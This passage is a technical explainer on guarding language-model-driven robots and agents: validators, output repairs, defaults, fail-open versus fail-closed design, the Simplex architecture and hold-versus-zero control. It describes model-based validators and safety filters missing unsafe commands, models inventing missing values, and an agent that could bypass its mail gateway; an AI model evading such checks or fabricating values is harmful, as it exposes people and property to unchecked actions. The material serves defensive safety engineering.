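Units are harder to check because a number alone doesn't show its unit. The value 30 stands out only because the base cannot go that fast. An arm joint could accept an angle of 1.5 in either degrees or radians, but 1.5 radians is about 86 degrees. Putting the unit in the field's name, as in `speed_m_per_s`, makes the mistake less likely but does not detect it.

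A reply can also contradict its own explanation. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), language models played a cooperation game, giving some reasoning and a choice in each reply. In 29 of 12,600 replies, the reasoning favoured one option and the choice field held the other. At that rate (0.2%), a robot receiving one command a second would get a contradictory one about every seven minutes, and the command's other fields could all be valid.

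### The same command can be safe or unsafe

The last check depends on the current state of the equipment as well as the command. An operator may set a machine to 100 RPM while its light curtain, a set of beams that detects anything reaching into the machine, is clear, but the same command is dangerous when something is blocking a beam. Switching on a heater may be fine when a tank is at 40 °C and unsafe at 92 °C.

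In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested language models on 15 pairs of cases for industrial controllers. Each pair combined one command with two machine states, and the correct answer was "allow" in one state and "deny" in the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly. The rules for a filling station came from a real control program, and the team wrote the rules for a mixing tank and a safety door.

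A validator that sees only the text of the command cannot reliably judge both cases in such a pair correctly, however capable it is, because its input is the same in both. If it always gives the same answer, it is right in one case. If it instead answers "allow" at random with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe one, which still averages one correct answer per pair.

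The team tested four open-weight models (7 to 24 billion parameters) on 50 cases, including the 15 pairs. The models first received only the command, then the command and the safety rules, and finally the machine's state as well. The team ran each model five times per case and scored its most frequent answer.

Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed all 50 cases and Mistral Small 24B denied them all. Because 33 of the cases were unsafe, Mistral Small 24B was right 66% of the time and Mistral 7B 34%, although neither solved a single pair. This is a good reason to distrust a validator's overall accuracy. Adding the rules didn't help. Without the machine's state, no model solved more than one pair in these runs, and the few successes came from random variation between calls.

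With the state included, Mistral Small 24B solved 13 pairs, Qwen 2.5 14B solved 11 and Mistral 7B solved 4. Llama 3.1 8B solved none and still denied 94% of the cases. When the team swapped the two states in each pair, the first three models correctly reversed both answers in 14, 11 and 4 pairs respectively, so they were responding to the values and not just to the presence of extra text.

A short program that applied the rules directly solved all 15 pairs. The same rules defined the correct answers, so the program was bound to succeed, and its success doesn't show that the rules would keep a real machine safe. But if engineers can write a rule as code, there is little reason to have a language model apply it. The models also had unusually good inputs, since every state value was current, complete and clearly labelled. The team executed none of the commands, and 15 pairs are too few to rank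 the models in general.

Filters for harmful text cannot replace this check. Taukoor and colleagues also tested two such filters without giving them rules or machine states. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands that the team had labelled harmless.

Even range limits are safer to check in code than with a language model. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 out-of-range commands when given only the text, and 32 when also given the rules. A numerical comparison would have denied all 35.

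The example robot's final check should read speed, position and obstacles from the sensors rather than rely on the model's description of them, because the model may be wrong about the corridor in the same way that it is wrong about the command. A software agent's final check should likewise use records from the system it acts on. For example, a request to send the welcome email is correct only if the customer has not yet received one, and the check can confirm that only from the mail system's records.

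### Rejecting the command or asking again

When a check fails, the software can reject the command, ask the model again, repair the reply or substitute a default. Rejection is the simplest option and doesn't require guessing what the command should have been. But it leaves the task undone, which may be a poor result if the only fault was a stray formatting mark.

Asking a model again works best when the new request includes the reason the last reply failed. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control program called Agent2Act, which lets a language model propose several motions for a robot. The program checks whether the robot can perform them and executes the highest-ranked one that passes. If none passes, it sends the reasons back to the model, which then revises its proposal. Without the reasons, the model may well repeat the same faulty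 reply, especially if its settings allow little random variation.

The main drawback is the delay. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) measured nine models that choose routes from camera images and found median response times of 1.7 to 22 seconds. At full speed, the example robot would travel 1.7 m before the fastest model responded, so it should brake while it waits. The customer agent has more time, but it needs a limit on the number of attempts.

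Asking the model again can only recover information it already has. If the model wrote a correct email address in the wrong field, a second attempt may fix the mistake. If nobody gave the model the address, asking again makes the model more likely to invent one, so the agent should look the address up or ask a person.

### How a repair can change the command

Some repairs to model output are harmless. In Peng and colleagues' system, a planner on a sidewalk delivery robot generates 64 short routes, and software draws and numbers the 18 highest-scoring ones on the camera image. The model outputs either the number of one route or a decision to stop. The parser removes formatting marks around the JSON, accepts "halt" as well as "stop", and accepts a bare number without JSON.

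The next repair is riskier. If the number is not one of those displayed, the parser treats it as a row number in the list of routes, counting from zero. If that also fails, the robot follows the planner's top choice or stops.

The route numbers are not consecutive, so a truncated reply can select the wrong route. In an example from a real drive, the model's explanation covered routes 9, 49, 42, 18 and 30 and described only route 30 as leading away from a pedestrian. Suppose the list had five rows in that order and the reply "30" lost its second digit. The parser would find no route 3, go to row 3 (counting from zero) and select route 18, which leads towards the pedestrian. Route 18 is a valid selection, so no later format check could detect the mistake.

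The robot might not follow route 18, because in the version that Peng and colleagues recommend, the model's choice only shifts the planner's scores, and the planner has learned to avoid obstacles. Four of the routes in the example headed towards a pedestrian, so it seems unwise to depend on their argument that any route the model picks is safe because the planner has already checked them all for collisions.

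Their final fallback has better support, because they also tested the planner without the model and measured how much worse the robot drives. On five real routes, the human supervisor had to take over 3.49 times per 100 m with the planner alone, compared with 0.87 times with the best combination of planner and model.

Choosing which part of a reply to read can also involve a guess. Suppose a reply contains a draft command at 1.0 m/s, followed by a corrected one at 0.3 m/s. A parser that takes the first block in braces, as the delivery robot's does, would choose the draft. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser that keeps everything between the outermost braces. It would extract both commands and the words between them, which is not valid JSON, so it would probably have to ask the model again.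 Here, that is safer than carrying out the draft command.

El Mir and colleagues are stricter. Their software prompts the model once more, with a reminder of the required format, and never infers a choice from words in the reply. This is wise, because a sentence such as "hunting the stag is too risky" contains the name of the rejected option. If the second reply also fails, they flag the round and exclude it from their statistics. This works for research data but not for a robot, which may be driving towards a wall when the reply fails.

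A repair can do the opposite of what the task needs, as with the speed command from the start of this section. If 30 was a speed in centimetres per second, the correct value is 0.3 m/s. Many controllers clamp values, replacing anything out of range with the nearest permitted value. Clamping turns 30 into 1.0 m/s, so a command to slow down becomes a command to drive at top speed, and the new value passes the range check.

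A repair is safe only if it cannot change what the command does. Removing spaces or formatting marks is usually safe. A repair that adds, changes or drops a value creates a command that the model never issued. The software should run all the checks again on this command, but it can pass them and still be wrong, as the clamped speed shows.

### Defaults that look like decisions

A default is a value or action the designers chose in advance. It is more predictable than a repair, but it can be hard to distinguish from the model's own decision.

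Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had language models replay an experiment on human cooperation. In each round, every model chose GREEN to cooperate with its neighbours or BROWN not to. The software tried up to ten times to get a readable reply, then recorded GREEN if it had none. The paper describes this as a safe default, and it does keep the simulation running, but it also records failures as cooperation, the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

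If the true cooperation rate is c, and a fraction f of replies fail and default to cooperation, the recorded rate is c + f(1 − c). In one simulation by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the models cooperated 29% of the time. If 5% of the replies had failed, that rate would have been recorded as about 33%. The neighbours would also have reacted to cooperation that no model had chosen. The researchers saw no such parsing failures with the model they used for their main results, so those results are probably unaffected. Their code also writes an error message next to each default, so the defaults can be found and removed.

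Doing nothing by default can also cause problems when time is limited. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. If a model makes any kind of error, the software counts its turn as waiting. This avoids a random click, which could use up one of the three mistakes the game allows. But in the real-time version the countdown keeps running, and four of the five models ran out of time in at least half of their missions.

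Waiting is also sometimes the correct move in this game, for example when a player must release a button at a particular moment. If the log contains only "wait", readers can't tell whether the model chose to wait or produced an unreadable reply. A robot that stands still is ambiguous in the same way. When Taukoor and colleagues tested a model that translates requests into machine commands, they counted five unreadable replies as failures to propose an action, not as refusals. Counting them as refusals would have made the model appear more cautious than it was.

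### Correct syntax and the wrong meaning

Software can avoid many of these repairs by forcing the model's output into a fixed grammar. Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) tested this on written instructions for robots in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*. A version of Llama-3 they had trained on such instructions first identified the actions and their details, such as the object and destination. A grammar then put the result into a standard form and checked it against a list of permitted actions.

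If the result was invalid, the software sent the model the original instruction, the previous reply and the error message. It retried a limited number of times, then replaced any result that was still invalid with an empty list of actions.

The team compared the outputs with reference answers for 66 instructions. The trained model alone gave 49 valid outputs, 24 of which matched the reference exactly (counts are converted from percentages). The grammar alone gave 47 valid outputs and 14 exact matches, and the combination gave 50 valid outputs and 32 exact matches. Adding the grammar to the model thus produced eight more exact matches but only one more valid output. In the combined system, 18 of the 50 valid outputs still differed from the reference.

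Some of those 18 may have been harmless. Eleven scored at least 75% on the team's similarity measure, which divides the number of fields two commands share by the number of distinct fields across both. But a seven-field command with one wrong field also scores 75%, and the wrong field could be the destination. The team compared text and did not run the commands on a robot.

One example in the paper is the command "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch". The reference answer is to bring the laptop to the couch, leaving out the book. In the paper's sample output, the robot grasps the laptop and brings the book to the couch. Both are valid commands, and no grammar can determine which one the speaker meant, so the robot would have to ask.

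The empty list contains no instruction to brake a moving robot. It could also be the correct result when there is nothing to do, so Huo and colleagues' system would be easier to connect to a fallback if it sent an explicit error instead.

Some systems apply a grammar while the model is writing, so it can produce only text that fits the required format. This prevents syntax errors but may increase the number of invented values. If the format requires an email address and has no way to express "unknown", the model has to write something that looks like an address.

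### Absent, null, zero, not-a-number and empty

A missing value can take several forms, and programs often confuse them.

| What arrives | What it may mean | A dangerous way to read it |
|---|---|---|
| No field | The model left it out, by mistake or on purpose | There is no limit |
| `null` | The value is unknown, or the sender wants to clear it | The value is zero |
| `0` | A real value, such as a speed of zero | The value is missing |
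| Not-a-number (NaN) | A calculation failed | The value is within range |
| Empty text or an empty list | Nothing was selected, or the model had nothing to write | Select everything |

Confusing zero with a missing value can make a stationary robot move. In Python, programmers often fill in a missing speed with `speed or 0.5`. This gives 0.5 when the speed is `null`, but also when it is zero, so a command to stand still sets the base moving at 0.5 m/s.

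NaN is a value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Standard JSON does not allow it, but Python's built-in JSON parser accepts it by default. Checking whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number always gives false, so a rule that rejects speeds above 1.0 does not reject NaN. Accepting a speed only if it is at least 0 and at most 1.0 is safer, because NaN fails that test.

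Clamping NaN is even worse, because the result can depend on the order of the arguments. In Python, if `speed` is NaN, `max(0, min(1.0, speed))` returns 1.0, which is top speed, while `max(0, min(speed, 1.0))` returns 0.

The difference between `null` and a missing field matters most when a program updates a record. Under JSON Merge Patch, a standard format for such updates, a field missing from the update keeps its existing value, while a field set to `null` is deleted. If the customer agent sends `"email": null` because it doesn't have the address, the update deletes the one on file.

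### A missing limit must never mean "no limit"

Suppose the customer agent has to delete some test records. The correct request names an action, a table and a filter, which restricts the deletion to records marked as tests. The model's reply stops just after the name of the table, and a repair routine adds the missing brace:

`{"action": "delete", "table": "customers"}`

This is valid JSON with a permitted action and a real table, and it also passes the structure check if the filter is optional. In SQL, the standard database language, a delete command without a condition removes every row in the table, so the agent would delete all the customer records because the end of a sentence was missing.

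The server should therefore reject any deletion whose filter is absent, `null` or empty. Emptying the whole table should require a separate command. A cap on the number of records per request also catches filters that are present but far too broad. If `max_time` is missing, the robot should reject the command or use the shortest permitted time. If the limit on gripping force is missing, it should use the weakest grip, unless that would make it drop something dangerous.

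Other parameters can have ordinary defaults. If the agent leaves out the language of the welcome email, English may be a reasonable guess for most of the company's customers. But a recipient, a record number or a destination has no sensible default, so the software should reject a command that lacks one it needs.

Models do not always report that they lack a value, and Taukoor and colleagues' results suggest that how they respond depends partly on the format. When the models had the safety rules but not the machine's state, Llama 3.1 8B gave no clear verdict in 15 of 50 cases and Qwen 2.5 14B in 37. In some replies, the models noted that values were missing and then assumed them. When the team repeated the test with a longer output limit, both models reached a verdict in all 50 cases, although the state was still missing.

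The instructions permitted only the answers "allow" and "deny", so the test did not measure how often the models would have asked for the missing values if given that option. The team recommends a third answer, "defer", which passes the decision to a check that has the necessary information. A robot's command format could include the same option for any field the model cannot fill.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools, applies the same principle when information about a tool is missing. Developers can add notes on how their tool behaves. If they don't, the specification's defaults are that the tool can change things, that the changes may be destructive, that repeating a call may have further effects, and that the tool interacts with outside systems.

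These defaults treat a harmless search tool like one that deletes files, so a cautious program may ask the user to approve every search. People soon notice this error, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's lists of permissions, and the developer can fix it by marking the tool as read-only. But the notes are only hints, and under the specification programs should not base decisions on them if they come from an untrusted server, since someone could mark a malicious tool as read-only.

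## Handling failure of the validator or planner

A check protects the robot only if it finishes. The validator may crash on an unforeseen value, wait for a database that never responds, or lose its network connection. The command it was checking may still be valid, but this has not been confirmed. The planner can fail in the same ways, or it can work correctly and find no plan.

### Yes, no and unfinished

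A validator can approve a command, reject it or fail to finish. Much code has room for only two of these results, usually in a variable that is either true or false, so the unfinished check ends up as one or the other. This Python code turns it into a yes:

```
blocked = False
try:
    blocked = validator.rejects(command)
except TimeoutError:
    log("validator timed out")
if not blocked:
    robot.execute(command)
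```

If the validator times out, the program logs the timeout, `blocked` keeps its initial value, and the robot executes an unchecked command. The programmer probably added the exception handling so that a slow validator would not crash the program. The code behaves correctly as long as the validator works, so ordinary tests won't reveal the fault.

An absent validator can also let commands through unchecked. Some programs call the validator only if its address is configured, so an installation missing that setting runs without checks. If a validator's rule file fails to load, it may return an empty list of violations, which looks like approval. In Python, calling an asynchronous function returns a placeholder, which the program must await to get the answer. Python treats the placeholder as true, so `if validator.check(command)` approves every command if the programmer forgot `await`.

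It is safer to execute a command only after an explicit approval:

```
result = "unfinished"
try:
    result = validator.check(command)
except Exception:
    log("validator failed")
if result == "allow":
    robot.execute(command)
else:
    robot.fallback()
```

Now any path that does not end in approval leads to the fallback, including paths the programmer never considered. The call still needs a time limit, because a validator that hangs raises no exception.

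Recording an unfinished check as a rejection is less dangerous than recording it as a pass, but still a mistake. It makes sense to ask the model for a different command when the validator has rejected the first one. But if the validator crashed before finishing, the original command may have been fine, and a model told that its command was rejected may replace a correct destination with a wrong one. It would be better to run the check again.

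A time limit that is too short can trigger the fallback too often. For physical robots, *AuthGuard-R* treats rare long pauses as more important than the average delay. If a validator checked each of the example robot's 50 arm commands per second and missed its deadline 1% of the time, the robot would start its fallback about every two seconds.

### The only path to the actuator

The same validator, with the same rules, can fail open or fail closed depending on how it is connected. In one arrangement, the planner sends each command to both the motor controller and the validator, which sends a stop signal if the command breaks a rule. This arrangement fails open, because if the validator crashes, no stop signal arrives and the robot keeps following unchecked commands. In another, the planner can send commands only to the validator, which forwards the ones it approves to the motor controller.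 This arrangement fails closed, because if the validator crashes, the motor controller receives no commands.

*AuthGuard-R* describes the second arrangement for ROS 2, open-source robot software in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages over named channels. An authorization node sits between the planner and the program that carries out movements, so the model's raw output never goes directly to an actuator.

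By default, any ROS 2 node on the network can send messages on a channel, so a forgotten test program could bypass the validator and send speed commands to the base. The motor controller has to accept commands only from the validator. ROS 2's security extension can enforce this with certificates.

For the customer agent, the equivalent is to give the mail server's password only to a separate gateway program, which sends only approved messages. No email goes out while the gateway is down. But an agent that can also run arbitrary commands on the company's computers may be able to reach the mail server without the gateway.

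### Failing closed without blocking a stop

The gate in *AuthGuard-R* rejects an ordinary mission action if a field is missing, the mission has expired, a signature is invalid, the information about the robot's state is out of date, a value comes from a source that has no permission to supply it, or an internal error occurs. It then returns a reason code and may request clarification or a newly signed mission.

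Applying this policy to every action would create a new hazard. Suppose the example robot is approaching the staircase when the gate crashes. The model outputs a stop command, which needs approval, but the gate cannot approve it. *AuthGuard-R* avoids this problem by authorizing emergency actions in advance, and a separate policy allows each one only in narrowly defined states.

Some of these actions carry risks. Releasing a dangerous force can free someone's hand, but it can also drop a heavy load, so the condition for releasing it matters. Returning to a marked safe position is the riskiest action, because the robot moves through the building while its authorization gate is down. The program that tests these conditions must not depend on the gate.

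The policy is so far a design rule with little evidence behind it. The paper reports 16 unit tests on subjects such as signatures, reuse of old missions and the audit log, but does not list a crashed gate among the subjects tested.

A backup validator could also keep the robot working. A second language model is easy to add but a poor replacement for a program that applies rules. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* describes a Blocksworld experiment in which GPT-4 replaced the usual validator and judged 100 plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A robot with this backup would have received 92 plans, 41% of them invalid, compared with 45% if it had no validator.

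### The Simplex architecture

It may be impossible to build a validator that can judge whether a command is correct, especially if the command comes from a neural network. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) offers a way around this problem. His Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

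Lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, use the Boeing 777 as an example. Its flight control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary controller based on the older 747.

The benefit is easiest to see with a standard reliability formula, which *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's, also uses. If a controller fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it works for a time t without failing is

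R(t) = e^(−λt)

If the complex controller fails once per 100 hours on average, it will fail during about one in 13 eight-hour shifts. In a Simplex system, such a failure should slow or interrupt the task instead of causing an accident, provided that the switch and the simple controller work. Engineers can therefore concentrate their verification on those two parts.

#### When to switch

The switch only needs to verify that the simple controller could still recover if the untrusted controller's command is wrong, not that the command is correct.

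Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and let τ be the longest time between a change in the system's state and the moment when the simple controller takes effect. The untrusted controller may stay in charge in state x only if every state that the system could reach within τ lies inside R:

Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

If the condition fails, or if the switch cannot evaluate it, the simple controller takes over.

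For some systems, engineers can calculate R. They look for a function V(x), similar to energy, that the simple controller always reduces. If every state with V(x) ≤ c respects the system's limits, a system that starts in that region will stay in it under the simple controller. Sha's method applies to systems that linear equations can approximate piece by piece.

#### The robot and the wall

A wheeled robot approaching a wall is simpler, because its verified controller only has to brake. At speed v, with braking deceleration a, the distance d to the wall must satisfy

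d > vτ + v²/2a

At 1.0 m/s, the example robot needs 0.5 m to brake. Suppose its distance reading can be 50 ms old, the switch runs every 20 ms, and the brakes take 100 ms to engage. Then τ is 0.17 s, during which the robot travels another 0.17 m, so the switch must act while the measured distance is still at least 0.67 m. If the switch waited until 0.5 m, the robot could hit the wall at almost 0.6 m/s.

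The formula assumes that the robot does not speed up before the brakes engage. This is true at top speed, but at 0.5 m/s a faulty controller could still accelerate the robot. The formula gives a stopping distance of 0.21 m at that speed. If the base can accelerate at 1 m/s² for the whole 0.17 s, it reaches 0.67 m/s and needs 0.32 m in total. The condition therefore has to cover the worst command that the untrusted controller could send.

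This switch also protects the robot if the validator hangs, because it measures the distance to the wall and doesn't wait for the validator's answer. If the only protection were a timer that reacted after half a second without an answer, the robot would need another half metre to stop.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the physical model behind it, as does the stopping-distance check in the ladder of fallbacks. Simplex also needs a state that the simple controller can return to. The welcome email can't be unsent, so the last chance to switch to the simple controller is before the agent sends it.

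### A planner that works without the model

A robot or agent that loses its language model can sometimes continue with an ordinary planning program. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, for example, the fallback plan must pass the same physical checks as the model's plan.

The framework can take four kinds of action: reconnecting a load, repairing a line, closing a switch between two lines, and starting a local generator. A program first lists the possible actions and shortlists the most promising. One language-model agent then combines these into several plans, and another chooses one.

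If the first agent fails, the framework builds plans from the same shortlist. If the second fails, it picks the plan p with the highest score under the fixed formula mentioned earlier, which in symbols is

S(p) = λ₁L(p) + λ₂N(p) − λ₃V(p) − λ₄I(p)

L is the weighted load restored, N is the number of critical loads, and V and I are the voltage and line-loading violations. The four λ values are weights that operators can adjust, for example to favour critical loads in an emergency.

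The formula lowers the score of an unsafe plan but does not exclude it. Suppose all four weights are 1. Plan A restores a weighted load of 4 and two critical loads but overloads one line, so it scores 5. Plan B restores a weighted load of 3 and one critical load with no violations, so it scores 4. The fallback chooses plan A despite the overload.

The final check is therefore essential. The framework executes only the first action of the chosen plan and then calculates the resulting power flow. The calculation must converge, every voltage must be within 5% of its nominal value, and no line may carry more than 100% of its rated load. Otherwise the framework cancels the action, returns the network to its previous state and continues with the remaining actions. It thus treats an unfinished check, in which the calculation does not converge, as a failed one. Dropping the rejected action also matters,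 because a fixed formula would choose the same plan again if nothing else had changed.

Cancelling an action is easy in a simulator, but on a real network, closing the wrong switch may trip a circuit breaker before anyone can reopen the switch. The framework first simulates each candidate plan on a copy of the network, and a real operator would need that simulation to rule out such an action before touching the switch.

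How well the fallback would restore power is unknown. In tests on the largest network, with 118 connection points, every language model reply was valid, so the fallback never ran. The closest evidence comes from a comparison with a search program that uses no language model. In five of six settings, this program restored 94% to 97% as much weighted load as the full framework, and in the sixth it restored 76% as much. This suggests that a planner without a language model can do well on this task, but the search program is more thorough than the fallback formula. Switching off the language model, as Peng and colleagues did with their delivery robot, could measure the fallback's performance directly.

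### Google Cloud's crashed policy checker

Failing closed can also do great harm, as a Google outage showed in June 2025. The outage disrupted the web checkout of Ventrata, whose status page *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

A program called Service Control helps Google check whether each request to its cloud services is authorized and complies with policies such as usage quotas. On 29 May, Google added code for new quota checks and released it region by region. The fault in this code did not appear during the release because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change.

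That change came on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time. The new policy data contained blank fields, and Google's database copied them around the world within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, it tried to use a value that did not exist (a null pointer) and crashed. In every region, it restarted, read the same fields and crashed again.

Requests to Google's services then failed with an error message because the crashed checker was in the path of every request. Nobody had decided that a quota check with blank data should block a customer's request. Gmail, Calendar, Meet and other office products were disrupted from 17:58 to 23:00 UTC (Google, 2025).

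Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used a prepared off switch to disable the faulty check everywhere. Recovery in one large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they needed. Programs can prevent this by waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay, so that they do not all retry at the same time. Service Control did not do this, and a fleet of robots reconnecting to one validator would need the same precaution.

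Google froze changes to Service Control and manual policy updates immediately after the recovery. It also promised to separate Service Control's functions so that the program "fails open" if an individual check fails, to spread policy data gradually, and to improve error handling. The report does not show that Google has completed the promised changes.

Failing open is sensible for quota checks. If the check is down for an hour, some customers may use more computing power than they should, but Google can limit or bill that use later. Failing open would be a serious mistake for authorization checks, because a stranger could then read a customer's files. Google's report does not specify which checks would fail open.

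### Choosing between open and closed

The choice depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how much harm it would do to block a right one. Let p be the probability that an unchecked action is wrong, W the harm if the system executes a wrong action, and B the harm if it blocks a right one. Failing open does less expected harm when

pW < (1 − p)B

If one request in 1,000 exceeds its quota, failing open is better unless a wrongly accepted request does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. In Blocksworld, however, only 40 of GPT-4's 100 first attempts at a plan were valid, so a robot should execute unchecked plans only if blocking a valid plan does more than 1.5 times as much harm as executing an invalid one.

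Few designers will have exact values for W and B, but a rough comparison often settles the question.

| Unfinished check | Harm if a wrong action goes ahead | Harm if a right action has to wait | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to delete customer records | The company may lose the records for good | Old records stay longer | Closed |
| Whether a customer has already had the welcome email | The customer gets it twice | The email arrives late | Closed at first, then ask a person |
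| A paying customer's usage quota | The provider gives away some computing power | The customer's service goes down | Open, with a temporary cap |
| Whether a new movement is free of collisions | The robot may injure someone | The robot stands still | Closed, and brake |
| Authorization for an emergency stop | The robot stops unnecessarily | The robot keeps moving | Open |

The value of p from normal operation can be misleading during an outage. The fault that stopped the validator may also have damaged the commands. For example, a corrupted map could both crash the collision check and send the planner in the wrong direction. For security checks, an attacker may cause the outage by flooding the validator with requests or sending input that crashes it. The requests that follow are then much more likely than usual to be malicious.

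This is why security guidance treats failing open as a flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists it as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely". In 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its list of the ten main security risks for web applications. The category includes both CWE-636 and null pointer errors like the one that crashed Service Control. Letting an unauthorized request through and crashing on a blank field can both happen because the programmer did not decide what the software should do when a check cannot finish.

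The harm from blocking an action can grow with time. Delaying a welcome email by a minute is harmless, but a customer who can't use an account for two days may leave. The agent can therefore fail closed at first and pass the case to a person after an hour, without sending the email unchecked.

A system that fails open also needs an alert, because every request succeeds and the check could be missing for months before anyone finds out.

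## Deciding whether to repeat the last command or send zero

When a validator fails closed, the motor controller gets no new command, but the motors still do something in the next 20 ms. The two simplest responses are hold, which repeats the previous command, and zero, which sends zero. The effect of each depends on the quantity the command sets.

| Type of command | Hold | Zero | Usually better for a short gap |
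|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The arm finishes moving to its last target and stays there | The arm moves to whatever position has the number zero | Hold |
| Velocity | The base keeps moving | The base brakes | Zero |
| Torque | The motor keeps pushing, which supports a load but accelerates a free joint | The joint goes limp and may drop its load | Hold if the load is unchanged, or zero if the joint has brakes |
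| Thrust | A hovering drone stays up but drifts | The drone falls | Hold, then land |
| Relative motion | The robot takes the same step again in every cycle | The robot stays where it is | Zero |
| Gripper | The fingers keep their grip or stay open | Zero force lets go, while zero width closes the fingers | Hold, unless the fingers have trapped someone |

Sending zero is often a poor choice for position commands because zero is a position the robot will try to reach. If the example robot's arm is reaching into a cupboard, a command to set every joint to zero degrees could swing it through a shelf. For relative motion, the problem is repeating the last command. A command to move 2 cm forward is harmless once, but a controller that repeats it 50 times a second moves the arm at 1 m/s.

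Most robots therefore need a separate default for each part of the command. If the example robot loses contact while carrying a cup, its base should get zero velocity, and its arm and gripper should hold. Liu and colleagues' trained fallback combined the two defaults by commanding no arm motion but repeating the last gripper command. For the customer agent, zero means making no call, and hold means sending the same request again, which could create a second record.

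### Why neither choice always wins

Even when the command is a single number, whether to repeat the last one or send zero depends on the system. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two options for a controller that sends commands over an unreliable network. He noted that researchers seemed to use zero mainly because it simplified the equations, while repeating the last command seems intuitively better because the right command is probably close to the previous one.

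His system follows the equation

x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k

Here x_k is the state at step k, such as the distance from a target, and u_k is the input that reaches the motors. A describes how the state changes without any input, and B describes the effect of the input. The controller computes the command Lx_k, where L is a fixed gain. If the command arrives, u_k = Lx_k. If the network loses it, the zero strategy sets u_k = 0 and the hold strategy sets u_k = u_{k−1}.

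Two small examples show how each strategy can fail. In the first, the state grows by 20% per step unless the controller corrects it:

x' = 1.2x + u

Suppose x = 1 and the controller sends u = −1.2, which brings the state to exactly 0 and leaves nothing more to correct. If the network loses the next command, sending zero keeps the state at 0, but holding the last command applies −1.2 again and moves the state to −1.2. After a second loss, holding moves it to −2.64.

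In the second example, something pulls the state down by 1 at every step, as gravity pulls on a raised arm:

x' = x + u − 1

With x = 0 and u = 1, the input balances the pull. If the network loses the commands that follow, repeating u = 1 keeps the state at 0, while applying zero lets it fall to −1, then −2, and so on.

The second example lies outside Schenato's model, which has no constant pull. In his model the ideal input shrinks to zero as the system settles, so zero seems more reasonable than it would for an arm carrying a load. A designer can handle the constant pull by splitting the input into a baseline that supports the load and a correction that changes from step to step. When a command goes missing, the controller keeps the baseline and sets the correction to zero. This works only while the load stays the same, because if the gripper has dropped it, the baseline pushes the arm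 upwards.

#### Putting a price on lost commands

To compare the strategies, Schenato used a cost that adds up over all future steps. For a single number it is

J = E[Σ (Wx_k² + Uu_k²)]

E is the average over the random losses. W sets the penalty for being away from the target, and U sets the penalty for using the motors. The network loses each command with the same probability p, independently of the others.

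When U = 0, so that the motors are free to use, the best gain for the zero strategy is L = −A (taking B = 1). Any command that arrives then brings the state to 0 at once. Until one arrives, x² grows by a factor of A² per step, and the chance that the system is still waiting falls by a factor of p. Starting from x = 1 with W = 1, the expected cost is

1 + pA² + (pA²)² + … = 1/(1 − pA²)

The sum is finite only if p is less than 1/A². This limit is the same whether the system sends zero or holds the last command, although the two strategies give different values of the cost function. Schenato's main example uses A = 1.2, which gives a limit of 0.694, so neither strategy can stabilize the system if the network loses more than about 69% of the commands.

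Solving his equations for A = 1.2 and W = 1, with the best gain for each strategy, gives the following costs.

| Commands lost | Zero, U = 0 | Hold, U = 0 | Zero, U = 10 | Hold, U = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.35 | 7.81 | 7.42 |
| 50% | 3.57 | 8.16 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 60% | 7.35 | 26.0 | 41.5 | 45.6 |

When motor use carries no penalty, sending zero always performs better, as Schenato proved. When the penalty is high, repeating the last command performs better at low and moderate loss rates, and sending zero performs better again near the limit. A high penalty favours small inputs that change slowly, so the previous command is a good estimate of the missing one. But at high loss rates, long runs of losses become common, and the repeated input eventually pushes the state past its target.

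The gain has to match the fallback. At a loss rate of 50% with U = 0, the best gain is −1.2 for zero and −0.375 for hold. The gain for hold is weaker because the motors may repeat the correction. Starting from x = 1, the input −0.375 brings the state to 0.83, three repeats bring it to 0.62, 0.36 and 0.06, and a fourth overshoots. If an engineer tunes a controller for motors that get zero after a loss, and a colleague later configures the motors to hold, the system can perform worse than it would under either strategy with the matching gain.

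Schenato assumed that messages are lost independently of each other and left bursts of losses for future work. His cost function does not account for walls, stairs or people. Comparing costs can help an engineer choose between hold and zero when a few commands are missing and the system is expected to recover by itself, but a low average cost does not make it safe to keep driving towards a staircase. He also mentions sending several future inputs in one message, so that the motors have a planned input if the next message is lost.

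### Scaling down the last command

A compromise is to repeat the last input but make it smaller each time. After a loss, the input becomes

u_k = φu_{k−1}

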